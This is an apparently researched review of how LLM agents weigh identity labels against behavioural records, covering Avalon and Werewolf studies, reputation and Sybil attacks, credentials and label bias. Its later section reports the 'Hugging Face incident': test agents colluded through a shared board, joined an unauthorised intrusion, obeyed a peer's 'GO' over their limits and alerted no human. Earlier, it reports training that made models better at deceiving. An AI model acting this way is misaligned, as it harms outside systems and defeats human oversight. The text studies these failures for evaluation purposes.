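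The agent, GRAIL, uses a factor graph, a network that links each player's unknown role to the teams, votes and quest results so far. The graph enforces the rule that exactly two of the six players are evil. It also includes a small neural network, trained on more than 100,000 recorded games without their dialogue, that estimates how likely a player with a given record is to be evil. The language model reads the discussion, but it can only output whether suspicion of a player should be higher, lower or the same. That output can move the player's starting probability slightly above or below 50%. After the first round, the agent approves a team only if it estimates that every member is more likely good than evil.

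Teams of four GRAIL agents won 75% of their games against computer opponents, compared with 71% for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and 40% for o4-mini. With 80 games each, the lead over DeepSeek-R1 could easily be chance, but GRAIL produced less than a tenth as much text. Against human opponents, teams of three agents and one person won 10 of 15 games (67%) with GRAIL and 4 of 15 (27%) with o4-mini. This difference is suggestive but not conclusive ($p=0.054$).

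GRAIL did better with the discussion than with the graph alone with all three sizes of Llama model, but a small model's reading of the discussion deserved little weight. As the researchers gave the discussion more weight, GRAIL's beliefs became less accurate with the 8-billion-parameter model but not with the 405-billion-parameter one. But without the graph, the 405-billion-parameter model won less often than the 70-billion-parameter one. Its good players tended to give in when an evil player asked to join the team.

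Xu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CSP4SDG*, take even more of the work away from the language model, which only translates the game log into a list of constraints. A solver then goes through every possible assignment of roles. It deletes those that the facts rule out, such as any in which a team that produced two fail votes has fewer than two evil members. It gives each remaining assignment $a$ a score:

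$$S(a)=\Big(\prod_{\text{claims that fit }a} w_A\Big)\times\Big(1+\sum_{\text{hints that fit }a} w_H\Big)$$

A claim is a firm statement, such as "I am Percival" (one of the good roles), and its weight $w_A$ is large. A hint is weaker evidence, such as a vote, and its weight $w_H$ is below 1. Suppose two equally likely assignments remain. A vote with weight 0.2 that fits only one of them raises that assignment's probability to 1.2/2.2, or 55%. A claim with weight 10 would raise it to 91%.

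The method thus treats behavior as decisive when it logically rules something out, but otherwise gives declared labels far more weight than behavior. That is an odd choice for a game about lying, since an evil player can also claim to be Percival. In the recorded games that Xu and colleagues used, adding claims to the hard facts raised the average probability given to each player's true role from 28% to 33%. But good players told the truth about their roles in those games. Only four games in the collection had good players who lied, too few to test the method properly.

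With hints, the solver scored 34%, compared with 27% for random guessing. GPT-4o mini scored 14% on the same discussions, and only 19% when the prompt included the solver's answers. A score so far below chance suggests a problem besides weak deduction, such as badly formed answers. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 did about as badly, but all these models are much older than the closed models Yang and colleagues tested.

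### Training a model to use the record

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, tried to teach the skill to the language model itself. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Rewarding only wins worked badly. In Werewolf, the win rate reached about 88% during training but ended at 38%. Many statements and votes contribute to a win, so the result gives little information about which of them helped.

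Rewarding correct guesses about hidden roles worked much better. For Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy rose from 55% to 78% in Avalon, and its score for identifying the wolves in Werewolf rose from 0.46 to 0.65. The breakdown by stage, from one representative training run in each game, is more revealing:

| Stage of the game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Avalon, first mission | 0.58 | 0.71 |
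| Avalon, second mission | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Avalon, third mission | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Werewolf, first day | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Werewolf, second day | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Werewolf, third day | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Before training, the model's guesses got worse as evidence accumulated, but after training its later guesses were better than its first ones. The untrained model apparently couldn't use a longer record to judge better, much like the small models in Zhou and colleagues' study, which judged their peers almost entirely by the current round.

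Zhang and colleagues then trained all the players on one side together, rewarding them for identifying roles correctly and for moving votes in a useful direction. The trained side's win rate in six-player Werewolf rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. Some of that gain may come from teammates recognizing each other's wording rather than from reading behavior. Because they shared one model, they could have learned to look for a turn of phrase that their opponents never used. Pairing the trained players with unfamiliar teammates would test this.

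The same training can also make models better at lying. In a variant of Werewolf, Zhang and colleagues rewarded a player on the wolf's side for steering votes toward an innocent player. The share of votes for its chosen target rose in all five models, by 2 to 29 percentage points.

### Reputations that outlast a game

When the same players meet repeatedly, they can also use what happened in earlier games, though its relevance depends on what stays the same. If roles are drawn at random each time, a player's past teams are no evidence about its current one. Its past habits can still help others identify its team if it behaves differently when it is evil.

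In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), five GPT-5.1 agents played 50 games of Avalon under fixed names. Roles were assigned at random in each game, and the agents learned them afterward and kept notes on one another. Ellawela measured each player's reputation by counting the positive words in the notes on the first 20 games. In the remaining 30, the two players with the best reputations received 45.6% more places on approved teams than the two with the worst.

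All five agents were the same model, so they probably had no lasting differences in character for the others to discover. Their reputations may have come from luck in the roles they drew. Agents called Alice "straightforward" 28 times after games in which she was good and once after a game in which she was evil, so a player who drew good roles early would have collected more praise. In that case, a reputation works like a label attached to a name and gives no information about the next game. Role luck in later games could also explain some of the difference in how often players were chosen for teams, if good players are chosen more often. Comparing players only in games where they had the same role would remove that possibility.

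Some agents noticed the danger of judging players by past games. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player had drawn an evil role this time.

Evil players can also build false trust within a single game by letting early quests succeed. They did so in 9 of 12 games when Ellawela set the model to medium or high reasoning effort, compared with none of six matched games at low effort and 27 of 76 other low-effort games. This makes a successful quest much weaker evidence that its members are good. Suppose the quest in the Alice and Bob example had succeeded. If evil players sabotage with probability 0.7, Alice's chance of being evil falls from 40% to 20%, but if they sabotage an early quest with probability 0.25, it falls only to 35%.

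Reputation is more useful when it records how well a party's words have matched its actions, and when the party's interests haven't changed. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, tested this in a game where 20 GPT-5 mini agents built industry and armies while using up a shared biosphere. If the biosphere ran out, everyone lost. Each turn, the agents announced whether and whom they would attack next turn, and the researchers compared the announcements with what the agents did.

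Agents' actions didn't match their announced plans 44% of the time, or 65% when the prompt allowed lying. Most mismatches were threats that an agent didn't carry out, or attacks on someone other than the announced target. Agents attacked after promising peace in about 0.4% to 2% of cases. Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch as a lie, but an agent may have changed its plan because the situation changed. The increase when lying was allowed is better evidence of deliberate deception.

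When agents could see how truthful their neighbors had been, the overall rate of mismatches stayed about the same, but the share of runs in which the biosphere ran out fell from 13% to zero. The published percentages are consistent with four runs out of 30 versus none out of 30, a difference that chance would produce about one time in nine. The amount of biosphere left at the end is firmer evidence of a benefit. It rose from 40% to 54% of the original stock when the prompt didn't mention lying, and from 46% to 61% when the prompt allowed it.

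Since the agents didn't become more honest, they may have gained by ignoring unreliable neighbors, but the totals can't show whether they did. A direct test would have a reliable and an unreliable neighbor make the same announcement and compare how agents respond to each.

### Knowing the enemy and acting on it

In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a program separate from the LLM agents tracked what each player in nine-player Werewolf should believe about the others. It updated the probability of each role after every event, and one version gave a statement less weight if the observer had reason to doubt the speaker. Across 200 matched pairs of games, the village won 39.0% of the time when these beliefs were added to the agents' prompts, compared with 20.5% without them.

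The village's improvement does not seem to come from villagers voting more accurately. The agents' actions matched the supplied beliefs only about 21% of the time, and giving the beliefs to the wolves alone helped the village more than giving them to the village alone. Gao and colleagues do not identify the cause.

A model that tries to influence other players without first working out their roles can win less often than one that does neither. Zhang and colleagues prompted untrained models playing villagers to work out the hidden roles, to plan how to influence the others, or to do both. Qwen3 4B won 21% of games with neither instruction, 30% when told only to work out roles, 12% when told only to plan its influence, and 34% when told to do both. The other models didn't show the same drop, but all five did best with both instructions.

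*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates judging whom to trust from acting on that judgment. In its framework, TASMAN, five parties negotiate 20 deals in a row, and each deal needs four votes. The same party secretly wants the talks to fail in all 20 negotiations. After each one, the agents score how much they trust each of the others, and they carry only those scores into the next.

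Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of scoring trust. In the first, the agent reports each party's good and bad acts, and a formula converts the counts into a score, using the same kind of beta model as for members' habits in the A7 example. In the second, the agent follows a fixed rubric, and in the third it chooses its own criteria. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. All three methods worked well in the harder of two settings, where honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth negotiation.

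But the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals. They helped only when the prompt also explained how to use them in proposals and votes. Grok's agreement rate then rose by as much as 23 percentage points, from 45.5% without scores to 68.5% with them in the easier setting. With the same instructions, Grok reached agreement 49.0% of the time when every score was fixed at 0.5 and 55.5% when the scores were random, so the instructions alone don't explain the gain.

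Better instructions could also have led the agents to form better scores. To rule that out, the researchers took the scores that Grok had formed without instructions and gave them to agents that had instructions. In the easier setting, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on the scoring method. The agents already had the information but had not used it. Sarker and colleagues call this loss the trust–agreement gap, which they define as the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its existing scores, under any instructions, minus the rate it actually reaches. The experiment shows only at least how large the gap is, because nobody can try every instruction.

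Under the voting rule, if the saboteur always votes no, a deal needs yes votes from all four honest parties to pass. An honest agent that has identified the saboteur should therefore realize that its own vote is decisive. But when an honest agent's rejection blocked an acceptable deal, the agent recognized this in only 0.8% of cases.

Some agents concluded the opposite, that the deal was already lost. One voted no because "City and Safety will reject again, so it fails regardless". Safety was the saboteur, but City voted yes, so the agent's own vote made the deal fail.

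Some of these rejections came from following the prompt rather than from a failure to reason. Some honest parties were prompted to bargain hard and hold out for better terms, which will sometimes lose them a deal they should have taken. The models also differed in how much they used their trust scores. In these decisive rejections, Gemini ignored or set aside its scores 74% to 94% of the time, and Grok 10% to 16%. The instructions barely changed how Gemini voted, even though it had identified the saboteur at least as reliably as Grok when both chose their own criteria.

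## What follows for agents that must decide whom to trust?

The saboteur in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations kept the same name through all 20 deals, which gave the honest agents time to identify it. But agents that hire and pay one another online often meet parties with no track record, and some of those parties can change their names at will.

An agent that relies on labels accepts false claims of membership, while one that relies on records turns away honest newcomers and can still come to trust an impostor that behaves well at first. How much evidence an agent needs depends on the stakes. Suppose a Blue agent gains 1 point by trusting A7 if A7 is Blue, and loses $L$ points if A7 is Gold. Trusting A7 gains points on average when the odds that it is Blue exceed $L$ to 1. With the earlier numbers, a declaration of "Blue" gives odds of 4.75 to 1, so the label alone is enough if the agent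 would lose fewer than 4.75 points by trusting a Gold. If 80% of Golds also claim to be Blue, that limit falls to 1.19 points. Seeing A7 favor Blues three times raises the limit from 4.75 to about 60 points, unless A7 is doing so to win that much trust.

### How records fail

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists several ways to cheat a reputation system. In whitewashing, a party with a bad record drops its identity and returns under a new one. Since a returning cheat looks like a newcomer, everyone has to distrust all newcomers, including honest ones, until they earn trust. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities, which can praise one another. A party can also build a good reputation and exploit it later, or spread false complaints about a competitor. False complaints could work well on language models, given how readily the models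 in Yang and colleagues' Werewolf study accepted accusations from players they trusted.

A newcomer can build a record only if someone works with it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) includes scenarios in which the best first choice costs more up front but shows how reliable a partner is. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, a Claude Sonnet model always bought this information when the prompt offered it as an audit. When the same information would have come from ordinary work with the partner, the model chose the option with the lowest immediate cost all seven times. Seven pairs is a small sample, but an agent with this habit could fail to try good newcomers. Models can also take advantage of their partners before anyone has a record. In the first round of two of *CoopEval*'s games with reputations, models other than Gemini did so 50% to 100% of the time.

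A good record can even make betrayal more tempting. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that attracts more business as its record gets better and longer, which also gives it more to steal. Let $v$ be the value that customers entrust to the agent in one round, $\theta$ the share it could steal, $f$ the share it earns as an honest fee and $\kappa$ the cost of setting up again afterward. Leaving aside the cost of doing good work, stealing instead of working changes the agent's earnings in that round by

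$$(\theta-f)v-\kappa.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can either earn a 10% fee on what it handles or steal half of it and pay 20 points to start again under a new identity. If customers entrust it with 10 points, stealing leaves it 16 points worse off than earning the fee. If they entrust it with 100, stealing leaves it 20 points better off. But it would also lose future business, so stealing in the second case benefits it overall only if starting over reduces its later earnings by less than 20 points. That is more likely if a new identity can attract customers quickly.

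One remedy is a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. If the deposit were 30% of the business it handles, the 20-point gain would become a 10-point loss. But deposits tie up honest agents' money too, and a newcomer may have little to spare. The analysis is purely theoretical, and language-model agents may not weigh future earnings this way.

### What does a verified identity settle?

A declared label is stronger evidence when impostors can't easily copy it. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) proposes giving each agent a long-lived digital identity and credentials, which are statements about the agent signed by a third party that both sides trust. An agent would prove that it controls the identity and show its credentials at the start of a conversation. The Agent Card in Google's A2A protocol is a weaker arrangement. *AI Identity* (2026) describes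 it as a file in which an agent advertises its own name, skills and address, so the card is only a self-declared label unless someone else vouches for its contents.

In the A7 example, suppose credentials cut the share of Golds who can pass as Blue from 20% to 1%. The label's likelihood ratio rises from 4.75 to 95, and the probability that A7 is Blue rises from 83% to 99%. A7's team is now nearly certain, but we still don't know whether A7 will treat other Blues well. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents that handle money. An identity credential establishes which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority, but showing that the agent is reliable requires separate evidence.

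Even a credential's statement of whom an agent acts for describes only a formal relationship. An agent that properly belongs to a company could follow instructions from a stranger's message, or pursue a goal the company never gave it, and its credential would still be valid.

Records also depend on identity, because an agent has to know whose record it is looking at. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent refused someone who had adopted its owner's display name, but accepted the same name in a new channel where it couldn't see the earlier exchange. An identifier that stays the same across channels would have helped.

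Still, a permanent identifier doesn't guarantee a useful record. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents and their ratings on public blockchains. By May 13, 2026, people had registered more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains, but only 3% to 15% had a valid registration file and at least one working service address. Creating or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents on one blockchain and less than half a cent on the other two.

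Many users seem to have taken advantage of those prices. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as part of coordinated Sybil activity. Without those reviewers' ratings, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base had no valid feedback. The flags are based on patterns of behavior, so some may be wrong, but that wouldn't change the low cost of manipulation.

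Gatta and colleagues describe the problem as a gap between protocol identity and economic identity. The registry can show that two ratings concern the same identifier, but not which person or company would suffer if that identifier's reputation fell. The identifiers are also transferable tokens, so a buyer could presumably acquire one along with ratings that someone else earned.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends tying every agent to a verified person or organization, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner. This would make it much harder to pass off one party's agents as independent reviewers. But one agent's misconduct might also damage the reputations of the owner's other agents. A public reprimand by the owner might limit that damage, as a reprimand by the group did in Chen's societies.

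Another approach is to give less weight to ratings from strangers. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rate a provider by tracing payments that connect it to parties the buyer already trusts. They used 157 days of records, covering 66 million agent transactions worth $6.1 million, to simulate attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost attackers 20% of those buyers' total spending, and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method that looks for buyers with similar histories. However, an honest newcomer may have no payments linking it to anyone the buyer trusts, and a payment doesn't show that the service was good.

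### How a label can distort the record

A label can also change how an agent interprets the behavior it observes, so the label and the behavioral record are not always separate pieces of evidence. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana et al., 2026) models this in a population of agents that exchange yes-or-no opinions. Each agent has its own opinions, a level of trust in every other agent, and one of two arbitrary labels that carry no information about the issues.

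When an agent receives an opinion, its perceived agreement $h$ is positive if it agrees and negative if it disagrees, and the size of $h$ reflects how confident the agent is. An $h$ of 0.5 means the agent gives the sender's answer a 69% chance of being right, and an $h$ of −0.5 means 31%. The agent comes to trust the sender more when $h$ is positive and less when it is negative. This can be sensible, because a sender whose answers seem right is more likely to be reliable.

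A biased receiver replaces $h$ with

$$h_{\text{biased}}=\begin{cases}h+b & \text{if the sender has the receiver's label}\\ h-b & \text{if the sender has the other label.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose $b=1$. Mild disagreement from an insider, at −0.5, becomes +0.5 and counts as agreement, so the receiver trusts the insider more. Mild agreement from an outsider, at +0.5, becomes −0.5 and counts as disagreement, so the receiver trusts the outsider less. An unbiased receiver would have ignored the labels and trusted the insider less and the outsider more.

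A shift of 1 is large, because in both cases it changes the odds that the sender is right by a factor of five. A shift of 0.2 would reverse the receiver's reaction only to messages it had given between a 42% and a 58% chance of being right, but it would still affect how much every other message counts. Suppose a sender whom the receiver neither trusts nor distrusts agrees and disagrees equally often, always at a strength of 0.5. An unbiased receiver's reactions cancel out. With $b=0.2$, an insider's agreement initially builds more than twice as much trust as its disagreement removes, while the reverse holds for an outsider. The receiver would therefore come to trust an insider more than an outsider with an identical record.

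The labels here are uninformative, so any shift they cause is an error. Even an informative label should count only once, but this rule adds it again with every message.

Trust in turn affects opinions. A receiver moves toward the views of senders it trusts and away from the views of those it distrusts, which makes it more likely to agree with trusted senders next time. Caticha and colleagues simulated 100 agents discussing five issues, with about 500 messages in each direction between every pair. They varied the size of the bias and the share of agents that had it, and found four collective states:

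| Bias in the population | Whom agents trust | What agents believe |
|---|---|---|
| Little bias, or few biased agents | Members of their own camp, whatever the labels | Two opposing camps unrelated to labels |
| Bias toward their own label, in nearly all agents | Their own label | Opinions divide along the labels |
| Strong bias toward their own label, but many agents ignore labels | Their own label | Opinion camps remain mostly unrelated to labels |
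| Common bias toward the other label | The other label, without forming stable camps | No consistent pattern |

The top row shows that distrust between camps doesn't prove label bias, since a population with no label bias still splits in two. The middle rows show that studying opinions alone can miss discrimination. The measure of how closely opinions followed labels runs from −1 to 1. It reached 0.60 when every agent had a bias of 0.5, but stayed at 0.03 when half the agents had a bias of 1, even though trust still followed the labels.

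These results come from simple mathematical agents, so Caticha and colleagues also tested whether a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, updates its trust in the same way. They gave the model one of its earlier opinions, on a topic such as whether difficulty is a necessary part of education, and some earlier statements by another agent. The model estimated the chance that the other agent's judgment was sound, with and without a new message that agreed or disagreed with the model's opinion. Of 712 changes in trust, 86% went in the predicted direction, and the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.85.

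In a separate test of opinions, the model read invented historical records and the conclusion of an analyst who had been right between 0 and 20 times out of 20. Of 550 changes in opinion, 94.7% went in the predicted direction. In two-fifths of the cases the analyst was usually wrong, so the model must usually have moved away from those analysts' conclusions. By contrast, Guo and colleagues' very small models moved toward a predictor even when told that it was never right.

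Both tests support the unbiased rule for one model at a low reasoning setting. Neither test included group labels, so they don't show whether a language model shifts perceived agreement by $b$, or by how much. Adding a group label to the other agent in the trust test would be a simple way to find out. If a mildly disagreeing message lowered trust in an outsider but raised it in an insider, the model would be behaving as the equation describes.

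### How did the agents in the Hugging Face incident recognize one another?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them communicated through a message board the agents had set up. About 700 then took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the messages and the agents' written reasoning. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

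The agents first noticed traces of one another in a software store they shared. They chose their own names, often based on their assigned tasks, and agents with the same task called one another "exact duplicates". When a newcomer said it had the same task as the board's founder, the founder, in its reasoning, went straight from that claim to deciding to share its notes and let the newcomer take over the research. The newcomer then assigned work to many others. Agents also wrote about helping their "peers" and the "collective", sometimes at the risk of failing their own tasks.

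The labels were mostly accurate. METR traced messages to their senders and found that a name usually referred to the same agent. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single internal research model, which may explain how they understood messages that outsiders could barely follow. The agents also used behavioral evidence, and some tested others' findings before relying on them.

Shared membership may not have been the main reason the agents cooperated. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the intrusion in its busiest hour found that 97 gave learning how their tests would be scored as a reason, while 21 gave helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning favors. Agents could give several reasons, and METR had little time to check the classifications. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together on some tasks, and believes this behavior carried over to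 settings where they were supposed to work alone.

Doubts about identity arose on July 13, when one agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another because of "handle confusion". A different agent noted that anyone could post under any name. An agent then introduced digital signatures by publishing a public key alongside its name, so others could check whether later messages came from the holder of the matching private key. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys, and the board held 429 signed messages.

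The signatures could show that two messages came from the same key holder, but nothing independent confirmed the key holder's identity when it first claimed the name. Not every agent checked the signatures, either. One agent treated a signature as just another label. It considered verifying the signature, went ahead without doing so, and then reported that it had acted on "signed" authorization.

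OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognized an action against outside systems as unauthorized and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and continued. Better checks on who sent the message would not have fixed this mistake, the most serious one, because a fellow agent had no authority to give permission. The first agent may have identified its peer correctly and misjudged what a peer was entitled to decide.

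Some agents were less trusting. One judged by conduct when it concluded that another was probably behind some malicious uploads and decided to avoid the activity. Others saw what the group was doing and declined to take part. The group could also restrain its members. One agent asked for consent to email an outsider and dropped the idea after another agent objected. METR found that some agents treated the board as an authority they could report problems to, but none tried to alert a human.

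We can't tell from the incident how much the labels mattered, because no comparison group of agents saw the same messages without names or claims of shared tasks. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and warns that the model made errors and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reading about. Copies of the same model had taken part in the incident. The quoted messages are therefore firmer evidence than the overall counts of motives.

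### What can evaluators measure?

The simplest improvement is to record who receives each action, because the bias in Lee's agents showed in whom they treated warmly rather than how often they were warm. Evaluators can then compare how much help, criticism, trust and access insiders and outsiders receive.

Caticha and colleagues argue that people can't determine the state of a population by testing agents in isolation, because it also depends on how many agents are biased and what they discuss. Their measure of discrimination scores trust between each pair of agents from −1 to 1, reverses the sign for pairs with different labels, and averages the results. This works when the groups are about equal in size. If 80 agents have one label, 20 have the other, and everyone fully trusts everyone, there is no discrimination, but the measure is 0.35 because same-label pairs outnumber mixed pairs by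 3,350 to 1,600. Subtracting average trust across groups from average trust within them gives the correct value of zero.

To separate the effects of labels and behavior, evaluators need tests in which the two conflict. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) provides a good design, in which an agent assigns work to four subagents. The prompt identifies the subagents by neutral letters, by their true model names, or by those names with two swapped, while the models doing the work stay the same. Other versions give true or false information about whether a subagent is a top-tier model or belongs to the same model family as the agent in charge. One subagent has a goal that conflicts with the user's interests, such as finishing the task regardless of security. If swapping two names moves work from one subagent to the other, the names are affecting the choice.

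A conflict test should also vary how reliable the labels are. In the A7 example, two acts that favor Golds should outweigh the label "Blue" if 20% of Golds lie about their team, but one should be enough if 80% do. An evaluator could let an agent watch each population, then count how many contrary acts the agent needs to see before it changes its mind. An agent that needed the same number in both would not be learning how far to trust the label. The evaluator should ask which team the agent thinks A7 is on and separately record how it treats A7.

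Tests of how agents use records of past behavior need to include parties that change identity. In one test, a scripted party could behave well under one name for several rounds before a party with opposite habits takes over that name. The evaluator can measure how much protection the old reputation gives by counting the bad acts before the agent withdraws its trust. In another test, a party could cheat, then return under a new name alongside an honest newcomer. If nothing distinguishes the two, the agent can't be expected to tell them apart, but the evaluator can measure how much the agent risks on either.

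The Hugging Face incident suggests one more test, in which a verified peer tells the agent to do something its user never allowed. The agent should refuse, however familiar the sender is. OpenAI is building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorized instructions. Such training could make a model distrust every sender, so the test should also include a properly authorized request from an unfamiliar agent.
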